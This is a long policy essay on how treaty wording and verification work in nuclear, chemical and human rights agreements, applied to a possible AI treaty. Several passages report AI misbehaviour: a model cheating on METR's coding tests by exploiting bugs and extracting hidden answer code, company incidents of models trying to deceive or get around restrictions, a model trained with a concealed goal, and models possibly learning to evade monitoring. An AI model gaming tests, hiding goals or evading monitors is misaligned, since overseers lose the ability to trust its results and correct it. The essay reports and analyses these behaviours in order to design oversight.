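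Russia is now asking for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, which the United States refused. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called for one in September 2026, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. In the same message, he questioned military biological work that some states carry out abroad "under the pretext" of prevention or other peaceful purposes. Because his complaint is about the purpose of this work, inspectors could confirm every fact in it and the two sides could still disagree.

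The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical and biological weapons under procedures that date from 1989. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia, China and 16 other states want a review of those procedures. Even an improved mechanism would begin only after someone had allegedly used a weapon, but a ban on making weapons should be verified before then.

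### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion (Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). Goldblat (1997) recounts that the lack of a definition led to a controversy over hydronuclear experiments during the negotiations. These experiments release small amounts of nuclear energy, and delegations had different ideas of "small".

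The United States decided from the start not to seek a definition of "nuclear explosion". A technical definition seemed unnecessary and probably problematic, according to the US analysis of the treaty in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. The analysis instead gives an illustrative list of activities that may release nuclear energy without counting as explosions.

What fills the gap is a shared understanding known as the zero-yield reading. According to Kimball (2026), in *The CTBT at 30*, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a US group that supports the treaty. The US State Department adds the word "supercritical", which refers to how the reaction develops. If each splitting atom causes *k* others to split on average,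 then after *n* rounds the number of atoms splitting in each round has changed by a factor of

*k*ⁿ.

After 100 rounds, a reaction with *k* = 0.9 has almost died out, while one with *k* = 1.1 is nearly 14,000 times as strong as when it started. Experiments that stay below *k* = 1 are called subcritical, and the zero-yield reading permits them although they release a little nuclear energy. "Zero" therefore refers to the yield from a growing chain reaction, not to all the nuclear energy released.

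Even this reading leaves some cases unclear. The US list of permitted activities includes fast burst reactors, in which a chain reaction does grow briefly before heat shuts it down. It also includes laser fusion. Nobody seriously called a 2022 US laser experiment a nuclear test, although it released about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, as much as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT.

China's chief negotiator said in March 1996 that the treaty would ban any nuclear-weapon test explosion "without any threshold". Kimball quotes this as evidence that China accepts the zero-yield reading, and it is fairly good evidence. But a ban on explosions of every size does not define what an explosion is. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, makes this point in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), saying that China and Russia may think the treaty permits small chain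 reactions as long as the blast is not too big.

### Tests too small to identify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization operates a global network of sensors to detect nuclear tests. In February 2026, it said that it could identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A smaller explosion may produce a signal that looks like a small earthquake or a mining blast. A state can also weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity (known as decoupling), so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock.

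On-site inspectors could look for radioactive traces, but the test ban treaty allows them in only after it enters into force, which requires all 44 states on a fixed list to ratify it. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

In February 2026, US officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the accusation "outright lies". RBC's *Как США со ссылкой на Россию и КНР обосновали мощность ядерных тестов* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude of 2.75 on the day of the alleged test and that anything but an explosion was very unlikely. The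 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization confirmed two tiny seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from the data.

A rough calculation shows why the signal settles so little. For hard rock in Central Asia, seismologists often relate magnitude *m* to a yield of *Y* kilotons by

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(*Y*).

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. A small earthquake could look the same, and so could a hidden explosion of nearly 400 tonnes, because a good cavity can weaken the signal around seventyfold.

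The charge against Russia is older and vaguer. In June 2019, US military intelligence said that Russia had conducted tests "that have created nuclear yield". The Arms Control Association called this statement vague at the time. An April 2025 State Department report says that Russia conducted supercritical tests after 1996 but, as RBC points out, gives no dates, places or methods.

Russia has denied the US accusations several times. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in February 2026 that neither Russia nor China had conducted "any nuclear tests", according to TRT World's *No covert nuclear tests by Moscow or Beijing, Kremlin insists*. In September, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called the accusations absolutely baseless and a sign that Washington meant to abandon its own obligations (RIA Novosti's *В МИД назвали обвинения США в несовместимых с ДВЗЯИ действиях беспочвенными*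 (2026)). Russia's ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that the United States has no evidence and cannot have any, according to Kashevarova's *Ульянов* (2026).

These replies deny the facts and don't mention the definition. Peskov's statement would be true if Russia had done nothing, but Russia could also defend the statement if it had set off small chain reactions that it did not regard as tests. An undefined term therefore makes even a flat denial less informative. To learn more, someone would have to ask whether Russia has produced a supercritical chain reaction at its test site since 1996.

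Once governments agree on the chain reaction as the dividing line, they can measure it. Kimball proposes installing instruments at the experimental sites to confirm that an experiment stayed subcritical. The instruments would count neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction from atom to atom. The US official in charge of nuclear weapons laboratories suggested a similar exchange with Russia and China in 2023. The wording is mostly settled, but there is still no permission to install the instruments.

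Missing a very small nuclear test may also matter less than it seems. Kimball cites a 2002 analysis by the US National Academy of Sciences suggesting that explosions below 10 tonnes add little or nothing to what experienced nuclear powers know about designing warheads. Verification can be good enough if it catches the breaches that matter. An AI treaty could apply the same standard to a computation limit, since a run slightly over the limit is rarely much more dangerous than one slightly under it. It could not apply that standard to escaped systems, because a single undetected copy might matter.

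### From wording to evidence in an AI treaty

The provisions below are invented. Each asks inspectors to establish something different.

| Wording | Observable fact | Method | What could remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No training run shall exceed 10²⁴ FLOP." | Number of chips, running time, power use, saved stages of training | Chip registers, data centre inspections, re-running samples | Whether there are undeclared chips |
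| "No Party shall permit a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without help." | Results on agreed tasks | Outside evaluators with access to the model | How to score the tasks; whether the model hid its abilities |
| "Developers shall be able to shut down every model they operate." | Time between the order and the last copy stopping | Unannounced drills, a list of running copies | Whether a real emergency would resemble the drill |
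| "Humans shall remain in control of decisions to use force." | Who decided, with what information, and how quickly | Decision logs, interviews, observed exercises | How much human involvement is enough |

The computation limit is the easiest to check, but counting chips is not enough. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second, so at full speed it would reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. Inspectors who find the chips know what the centre could do, but they still have to find out whether it was used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions all month.

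Power use and the traffic between chips give some indication, because training usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly. A stronger method requires the developer to save the model at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training between two saved stages, and compare the result. If the developer has falsified 2% of the intervals and inspectors repeat 100 of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

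1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This check establishes that the declared training took place as described, within the small numerical differences that chips produce. It does not detect a second training run in an undeclared building. To find such a run, inspectors need sales records, satellite images, intelligence or a whistleblower.

Much of the technology needed for verification does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many ideal solutions are not technologically feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Such access could be hard to negotiate, since a government would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that may also be used for military work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds it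 unclear how to combine methods so that they cover one another's weaknesses without creating new ones. For example, a monitoring device on every chip might also give spies access to the system.

Verifying a capability limit or a ban on secret loyalties requires access to the model itself. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams searched for a goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Inspectors who could only question a model would therefore be able to verify little. Even full access would not guarantee detection, because the designers of a real secret loyalty would have tried harder to conceal it, and inspectors would not know in advance that there was anything to find.

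Inspectors can test compliance with a shutdown duty on the copies of an AI system that the developer has listed. Human control is much harder to verify. Suppose an officer approves 400 targets in an eight-hour shift and rejects none. The log shows that he had an average of 72 seconds for each, and an exercise with deliberately wrong targets would show how many he catches. Two honest inspectors could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether he was in control, because, unlike with nuclear tests, there is no agreed dividing line to measure against. Armies are also unlikely to hand such logs to a rival.

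### Three results for one model

Such disagreements can also arise over a capability limit. It produces a number, but METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, showed in June 2026 that the number can depend heavily on the scoring.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is roughly

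1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ).

Here *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, since the formula gives 50% when *t* = *h*.

In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same testing software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with an invented treaty limit of 40 hours, a normal working week.

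| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over a 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No, but the interval reaches the limit |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, but the interval begins far below the limit |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

For example, if a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if evaluators leave out the four cheating attempts. Evaluators who watched the same ten attempts could therefore put the model's horizon below, above or at exactly 16 hours.

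None of the three rules is obviously right for a treaty. There is good reason to count cheating as failure, because a model that reads the answer has not shown that it could do the work. But the ability to get around a test's rules is itself worrying, and under METR's usual rule, using it lowers the model's score. A developer could then stay under a treaty limit because its model cheats. Counting cheating as success removes this advantage, but may rate a model as a superhuman programmer when it is only mediocre at programming and good at finding answer keys.

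METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a reasonable way to advise the public, but a government accused of a breach would be unlikely to accept it. The parties to a treaty with a capability limit therefore need to agree on the tasks, the instructions to the model, the scoring rule, and whether the best estimate or the edge of the interval counts. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the rules give contradictory results, the treaty could require new tests with the loopholes closed and restrict the model until they are finished.

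Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem with the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. Rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada could make a Soviet test look about three times its true size. In the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the geology explained the readings. The two governments measured explosions together at each other's sites in 1988 and agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, 16 years after agreeing on the limit.

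### Checking the process instead of the result

Supporters of general wording can reply that inspectors can check whether a developer keeps records, lets evaluators in and reports incidents, without having to decide whether humans are "in control". Similarly, financial auditors can tell whether a company has kept proper accounts, even though they can't prove that it is honest.

METR's evaluation partly supports this reply. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and answers to questions about risk. It also shared information about internal incidents, some of which involved attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. METR could not measure the model's time horizon reliably, but it learned that OpenAI's monitoring caught bad behaviour and that staff reported it. METR found this reassuring because the same monitoring might also catch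 worse behaviour.

The evaluation also shows the limits of voluntary access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A treaty could give evaluators a right of access and let them report a breach to the other parties without the company's consent, while still protecting technical secrets.

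Incident reports are also hard to interpret, because a company that reports no incidents may have safe systems or poor monitoring. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Inspectors can partly test a company's monitoring by planting harmless fake incidents. If staff catch 15 of 20, their detection rate is about 75%, so 6 reports of real incidents suggest that about 8 occurred. This estimate is too low if real incidents are harder to spot than planted ones, as they probably are when a model is trying to hide them.

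The Biological Weapons Convention shows the weakness of reporting without verification. Since 1987, its parties have exchanged yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Many states don't submit them, and no inspector confirms those that arrive, so a false report is hard to tell from a true one.

Process duties also need precise definitions. A duty to "keep adequate records" is as hard to verify as the general term, but an inspector can check a duty to "log every action an agent takes outside its test environment and keep the logs for five years". If a developer deletes its logs after two years, other states can establish that breach without agreeing on whether anyone lost control of the agent.

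## Do vague obligations change what states and companies do?

States and companies can comply with a treaty without changing what they do. If a treaty required AI developers to keep an agent's logs for one day, almost all of them would comply, but most would have kept the logs anyway. To judge whether an obligation works, researchers have to compare what states and companies did with what they would have done without it. Researchers disagree about how much difference treaties usually make, and few have isolated the effect of the wording.

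### Honest misreadings and easy promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the wording leaves the duty unclear, the state lacks the money or skills to carry it out, or the change takes longer than other parties expected. They say an accused state can cite ambiguity in its defence. If the state reads an unclear term differently in good faith, and no court has authority to decide, an outsider often can't say that it broke the treaty. They also think a general standard can work better than detailed rules when the parties trust whoever applies it. Their example is the North Atlantic Treaty, which has lasted although its central duties are very general.

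However, good faith is hard to establish. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a party's territory. The Soviet Union built some up to 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the American silence had encouraged this. With the first radars, the Soviet Union could have been interpreting "periphery" honestly, testing how loosely it could interpret the word, or both. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty.

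Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states usually comply because they promise so little. They give the example of a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because school orchestras make no more mistakes than before after a 75% cut in rehearsals. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments avoid treaties that they expect to break.

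A treaty's "depth" is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states have more to gain from cheating. In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of retaliation for cheating are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

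The historical evidence is suggestive. When trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made it much harder for an offender to block retaliation. Most of the reductions in ozone-damaging gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. An AI developer that already has a safety team can likewise fully keep a promise to maintain one without changing what it does.

Precise wording does not guarantee compliance. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it harder to judge Japan's conduct on its Pacific islands. But its limits on ship size were exact, and Downs and colleagues find that several parties exceeded those too. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is clear enough that its parties have not argued about its meaning, yet some missed their targets.

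A precise rule also has to be easy to check and backed by penalties. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal level. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which removed a major reason for the discharges. Compliance was almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. Both rules were precise, but port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks, and detaining a ship cost its operator about $20,000 a day. For AI, this is a reason to prefer duties that inspectors can check before an accident, such as having a working shutdown mechanism, provided that somebody can penalise developers who do not comply.

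### "Shall" and "may" in the same agreement

States tend to write vaguely about the hardest subjects, so comparing vague treaties with precise ones reveals little about the effect of wording. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, partly avoid this problem by studying the Paris Principles, whose drafters chose their words in a hurry. The Principles, which don't concern AI, describe how a country should set up an independent institution to protect human rights.

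Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in 1991, and most governments did not send anyone. Four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, privately wrote a draft. The meeting adopted it on the last day without debate, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged two years later. Governments therefore had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked.

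Linos and Pegram checked the institutions of 107 countries for 22 safeguards, such as the power to investigate or protection against dismissal. The Principles recommend eight of them firmly, mostly with the word "shall". They mention nine in flexible language that is vague, conditional or optional, mostly with "may", and omit the other five. Before the Paris meeting, institutions had on average 63% of the safeguards that later received firm wording and 64% of those that received flexible wording. Experts rated the two groups as equally difficult to introduce.

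The table gives the estimated chance that an institution had each kind of safeguard, after adjusting for differences such as income, democracy and human rights.

| Countries | Firm wording, before Paris | Firm wording, after | Flexible wording, before | Flexible wording, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

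Firm wording apparently worked even though the agreement was not binding. Flexible wording did no better than leaving a safeguard out altogether. In authoritarian states, the flexibly worded safeguards became rarer. Linos and Pegram suspect a trade-off, in which a government that wanted to look respectable without creating a strong watchdog could adopt every firmly worded safeguard and resist the others.

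The average authoritarian institution gained about 1.3 firmly worded safeguards (8 × 0.16) and lost 1.8 flexibly worded ones (9 × 0.20). By this rough count, it ended up with slightly fewer of the recommended safeguards than before.

In Chile, politicians used the flexible wording openly. Most human rights institutions in Latin America can receive complaints from individuals, but the Principles make this power optional. The Chilean minister Antonio Viera-Gallo argued that the Principles did not treat the power as indispensable. The institution that Chile created in 2009 does not have it. A UN representative objected that it would be the only one in the region without this power. Campaigners then ended up arguing against a strict application of the Principles, because the regional custom was better.

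The before-and-after comparison is the weaker part of the study. It compares different countries, only 30 of them authoritarian, so some of the decline could have other causes. A second comparison covers only institutions created after 1991 and looks at which safeguards each country chose. It also finds that firm wording mattered and flexible wording did not.

It is harder to rule out that countries were copying existing commissions rather than responding to the wording. The drafters knew human rights commissions well but knew little about ombudsmen (officials who investigate individual complaints), so they tended to give features typical of ombudsmen flexible wording or leave them out. A country that copied the Australian or French commission would have adopted many of the firmly worded features whatever verb the text used. The Chilean debate suggests that the verbs also mattered, but it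 is one case.

Grading also reinforced the firm wording. A network of human rights institutions gave an "A" to members that had all the firmly recommended features, and the grade affected their speaking rights at the UN. Features that institutions "may" have were harder to grade. But Linos and Pegram find tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan would have created institutions sooner under looser wording.

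In a later summary, Linos and Pegram warn that climate agreements could have the same effect, leading states to concentrate on clearly worded duties to cut emissions and neglect vaguer ones to adapt to warming. AI treaties carry a similar risk. If a treaty required developers to test models before release but only encouraged them to monitor the models afterwards, a company with 50 safety engineers might move them all to testing.

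### Lasers in the ABM Treaty

The Paris Principles offered governments options, but a state can also exploit wording that looks like a prohibition. The ABM Treaty defined a missile defence system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying such systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. An agreed statement attached to the treaty dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles", for which lasers were the obvious candidate. It said that if such systems appeared, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

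For 13 years, the United States officially understood the treaty's ban to cover lasers in space. In October 1985, while President Reagan was promoting a space-based missile defence, his administration announced that the treaty permitted their development and testing. The two readings differed in how they connected the same words.

| | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Currently consisting of" | Gives the technology of 1972 as an example | Limits the definition to the technology of 1972 |
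| Ban on space-based systems | Covers lasers | Does not cover lasers |
| Agreed statement | Stops parties from deploying even fixed, land-based lasers without agreement | Is the only rule on lasers, and restricts only their deployment |
| Testing a laser defence in space | Forbidden | Allowed |

Supporters of the broad reading argued, with some reason, that the negotiators would not have needed to add a statement about future technologies if the treaty already covered them. Opponents could answer that the statement filled a gap, because Article V did not apply to fixed systems on land. They also pointed out that the broad reading would have left both countries free to develop the most ambitious missile defences, under a treaty meant to prevent a race in them.

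The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading, as did many American senators, who said the Senate had approved a different treaty. Within days, the administration said it still considered the broad reading correct but would keep its programme within the traditional one. Congress later used its control of the budget to enforce that limit. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002 without any court having ruled on which reading was correct.

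Even the traditional reading left some discretion, because it banned tests of missile defence "components" and someone had to decide what counted as one. Chayes and Chayes report that the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against internal rules. The unit approved devices that could not work as components, usually because they had too little power. The lawyers applied the rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret, and outsiders might not be able to observe the devices' limits. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

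The treaty therefore did restrain the American programme, though mainly because Congress insisted on one reading. Many governments have no legislature able and willing to do that. An AI treaty that defined dangerous systems by examples would be open to the same argument. If its list began "currently including large language models", a developer with a different design could argue that the treaty didn't cover it.

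### Knockout gas as "law enforcement"

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets states use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" but doesn't define law enforcement. Everyone accepts that the police may use tear gas. The dispute is about incapacitating agents, which act on the brain and make people unconscious or confused.

On the narrow reading, the police may use only riot control agents against people. The Convention defines these as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. On the broad reading, the word "including" makes riot control one example among several, so the police may also use stronger chemicals, provided the types and quantities suit the purpose.

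In October 2002, armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol containing a chemical related to the painkiller fentanyl, then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the chemical and the lack of prompt medical care. Russia regarded the operation as lawful law enforcement. The Convention's text left unclear whether a government could use a potentially lethal gas on its own citizens, and its institutions never ruled that the operation was a breach.

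The parties answered part of that question 19 years later. In December 2021, they decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that using such chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. Russia and China voted against. The decision doesn't cover other ways of delivering the chemicals, such as darts, and its legal effect on the states that opposed it is open to argument because not all the parties agreed to it. But it makes the broad reading harder to defend, since any government that repeats the Moscow operation will know that most of the voting parties consider it illegal.

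An AI treaty would probably need similar exceptions, such as for safety research or national defence. If it left "safety research" undefined, a laboratory could train a model to escape from its test environment and call the project safety research, perhaps sincerely. The parties might need years to agree on what the exception covers, and an accident might happen before they do.

### Companies that set their own limits

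In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul in 2024, each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, but could choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk.

Twelve companies published frameworks, but some of the original 16 signatories did not. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded their frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

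This resembles what happened with the Paris Principles, because most of the leading companies did the firm task of publishing a document but stayed vague on the looser one of deciding when to stop developing a product. The difference in wording may not be the cause, though, since publishing a document is also much easier. The low scores are not evidence that companies broke their promises, because the companies never agreed to those 65 criteria, and a company with a very high threshold could keep its Seoul promise while taking large risks.

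A company can also change a threshold it set itself. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement. There is a reasonable argument for this clause, since one careful company adds little safety by stopping alone. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to loosen their limits, possibly without any of them breaking a commitment.

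A shared threshold would prevent this. In *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the Centre for Future Generations urged governments to take the first steps towards standard thresholds at the Paris summit, but the summit produced no thresholds.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the White House from 2023, in more detail. They scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies had promised to invest in security to protect the weights of their models from theft, but had not specified an amount or standard. On this commitment, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

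Loose wording may not explain that result, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and a zero may reflect silence rather than weak protection. Neither study sorts the promises by how firmly the companies worded them, so neither can test whether companies keep specific promises better.

The Paris Call of November 2026 has a firmer promise about shutdown mechanisms, but it too sets no common risk limits for companies (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety, an independent non-profit (CeSIA, 2025), thinks the Call "lacks teeth". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, and BetaKit finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

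These criticisms are fair, but they don't yet show that the text will fail. The Paris Principles had no sanctions either, and many governments followed their firm parts. But the Principles had a list of features that outsiders could check and a group that graded them. The Paris Call would need something similar, such as a published record of which signatories have tested their shutdown mechanisms and how long shutdown took.

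### Disagreement comes before the vague word

CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, helped organise the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, which left the choice of red lines to governments. When a critic complained about this, he replied that including a specific line "would have been likely suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team was too unsure of the wording. If campaigners who broadly agree could not settle on one line, it is not surprising that several governments and competing companies left out shared limits.

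States sometimes agree to vague obligations because they don't want to act. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional arms, argues that when states disagree about whether to create an institution but face public pressure to do so, they create a weak one to save face. In such cases, more precise wording would not make them willing to act.

The main problem with nearly all the evidence on vague wording is separating the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the subject. Suppose states keep 90% of their precise promises and 40% of their vague ones. If the vague promises were about harder subjects, and states would have kept only 45% of them in precise wording, then the wording accounts for 5 points of the 50-point gap and the difficulty of the subject for the other 45. Nobody can observe that 45% rate directly, because the precise versions of those promises don't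 exist.

The two treaty disputes show that governments sometimes exploit vague terms, and that settling the meaning can take many years. They can't show how often governments do this. People remember the ABM Treaty's "other physical principles" and the Convention's "law enforcement" because governments fought over them, while vague terms that caused no trouble attract less attention.

The Paris Principles are the best evidence here because much of their wording resulted from haste rather than disagreement between governments. The wording of AI texts is unlikely to be accidental in the same way. Even comparing the firm and loose parts of the Paris Call would be misleading, since companies may have committed to shutdown mechanisms because they already had them.

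## Can a state invoke a vague term when the danger comes?

A state invokes a provision when it relies on it, for example to demand information, call a meeting, bring a claim or justify a measure. For a state to do this in an AI emergency, the term has to cover the event, somebody has to be entitled to decide that it does, and the decision has to have consequences.

Suppose an AI agent built in state A spreads through the computers of state B's hospitals, and A insists that its engineers have it under control. B says that this is "loss of control" under a treaty they have both joined. If nobody has authority to decide, A can disagree. If a council decides for B but can only express concern, the hospitals are no better off. Vague wording mainly makes it harder to decide whether the term applies, and a treaty can partly make up for this through the powers it gives the council to act on its decision.

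Four existing treaties handle these steps in different ways.

| Treaty | Wording | Who decides | What follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 39 | "Threat to the peace", undefined | The Security Council | Recommendations, binding sanctions or force | The veto |
| Genocide Convention | Listed acts, with intent to destroy a protected group | The International Court of Justice | Interim orders and a binding judgment | Intent is hard to prove |
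| International Health Regulations | A general definition and four questions | The state reports; the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares | Non-binding recommendations | Late declarations, and states that ignore them |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | "Extraordinary events" | The state that wants to leave | It may leave after three months | Nobody can overrule it |

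### "Threat to the peace" in the UN Charter

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. The Charter defines none of these terms. Once the Council finds such a threat, breach or act, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member.

The Council has applied the term "threat to the peace" to much more than armies crossing borders. It found such a threat in white minority rule in Rhodesia in 1966 and in Libya's failure to renounce terrorism in 1992. In September 2014, it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Given these precedents, the Council could surely apply the term to an AI system that nobody can stop.

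The Ebola resolution is a weaker precedent than it looks. The worst-affected governments wanted help, the vote was unanimous, and the Council mainly asked states to send medical support and lift travel restrictions. It imposed no sanctions. Nobody has tested whether the Council would act against a country that was the source of an epidemic and refused outside help.

Article 39 also matters when AI is used to concentrate power within a state. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and a government that had used AI to cancel an election would probably cite it. But the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which begins with Article 39. In 1994, the Council used that chapter to authorise force against the military rulers of Haiti, who had overthrown an elected president. It stressed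 that the situation was unique, presumably to reassure other governments that it was not setting a precedent.

The vote is usually a bigger obstacle than the wording. A Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes, with none against from the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. If an AI agent escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory, the country responsible could therefore block any sanctions.

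Disagreement can also delay or block action. The WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, but the Security Council adopted its first resolution on the disease only on 1 July, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the WHO. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a resolution on climate change and security that 12 members supported.

### Intent in the Genocide Convention

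Koremenos rated the Genocide Convention as very vague, but the intent requirement in its definition of genocide is demanding. Genocide is any of five listed acts, such as killing members of a group, committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such". Under Article IX, any party can take a dispute over whether acts meet this definition to the International Court of Justice, where no state has a veto.

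The Court can act quickly at the start of a case. South Africa sued Israel on 29 December 2023, alleging genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies, and the Court ordered interim measures four weeks later. At that stage South Africa didn't have to prove genocidal intent, only that the rights it wanted to protect were plausible and that there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The claimant doesn't need to be a victim. The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya minority, and in 2022 the Court confirmed that it could, because all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide. A similar court clause in an AI treaty could let a small state sue before an escaped system reached its computers.

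The intent requirement becomes a serious obstacle when the Court makes its final ruling. The Court infers intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. In 2015, it found that both Croatian and Serb forces had committed acts listed in the Genocide Convention during the wars of the 1990s, but that neither side had meant to destroy the other group, so it rejected both countries' claims. The Convention gave it no power to rule on whether those acts were war crimes. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, which took 14 years, the Court found that only the massacre at Srebrenica met the definition of genocide.

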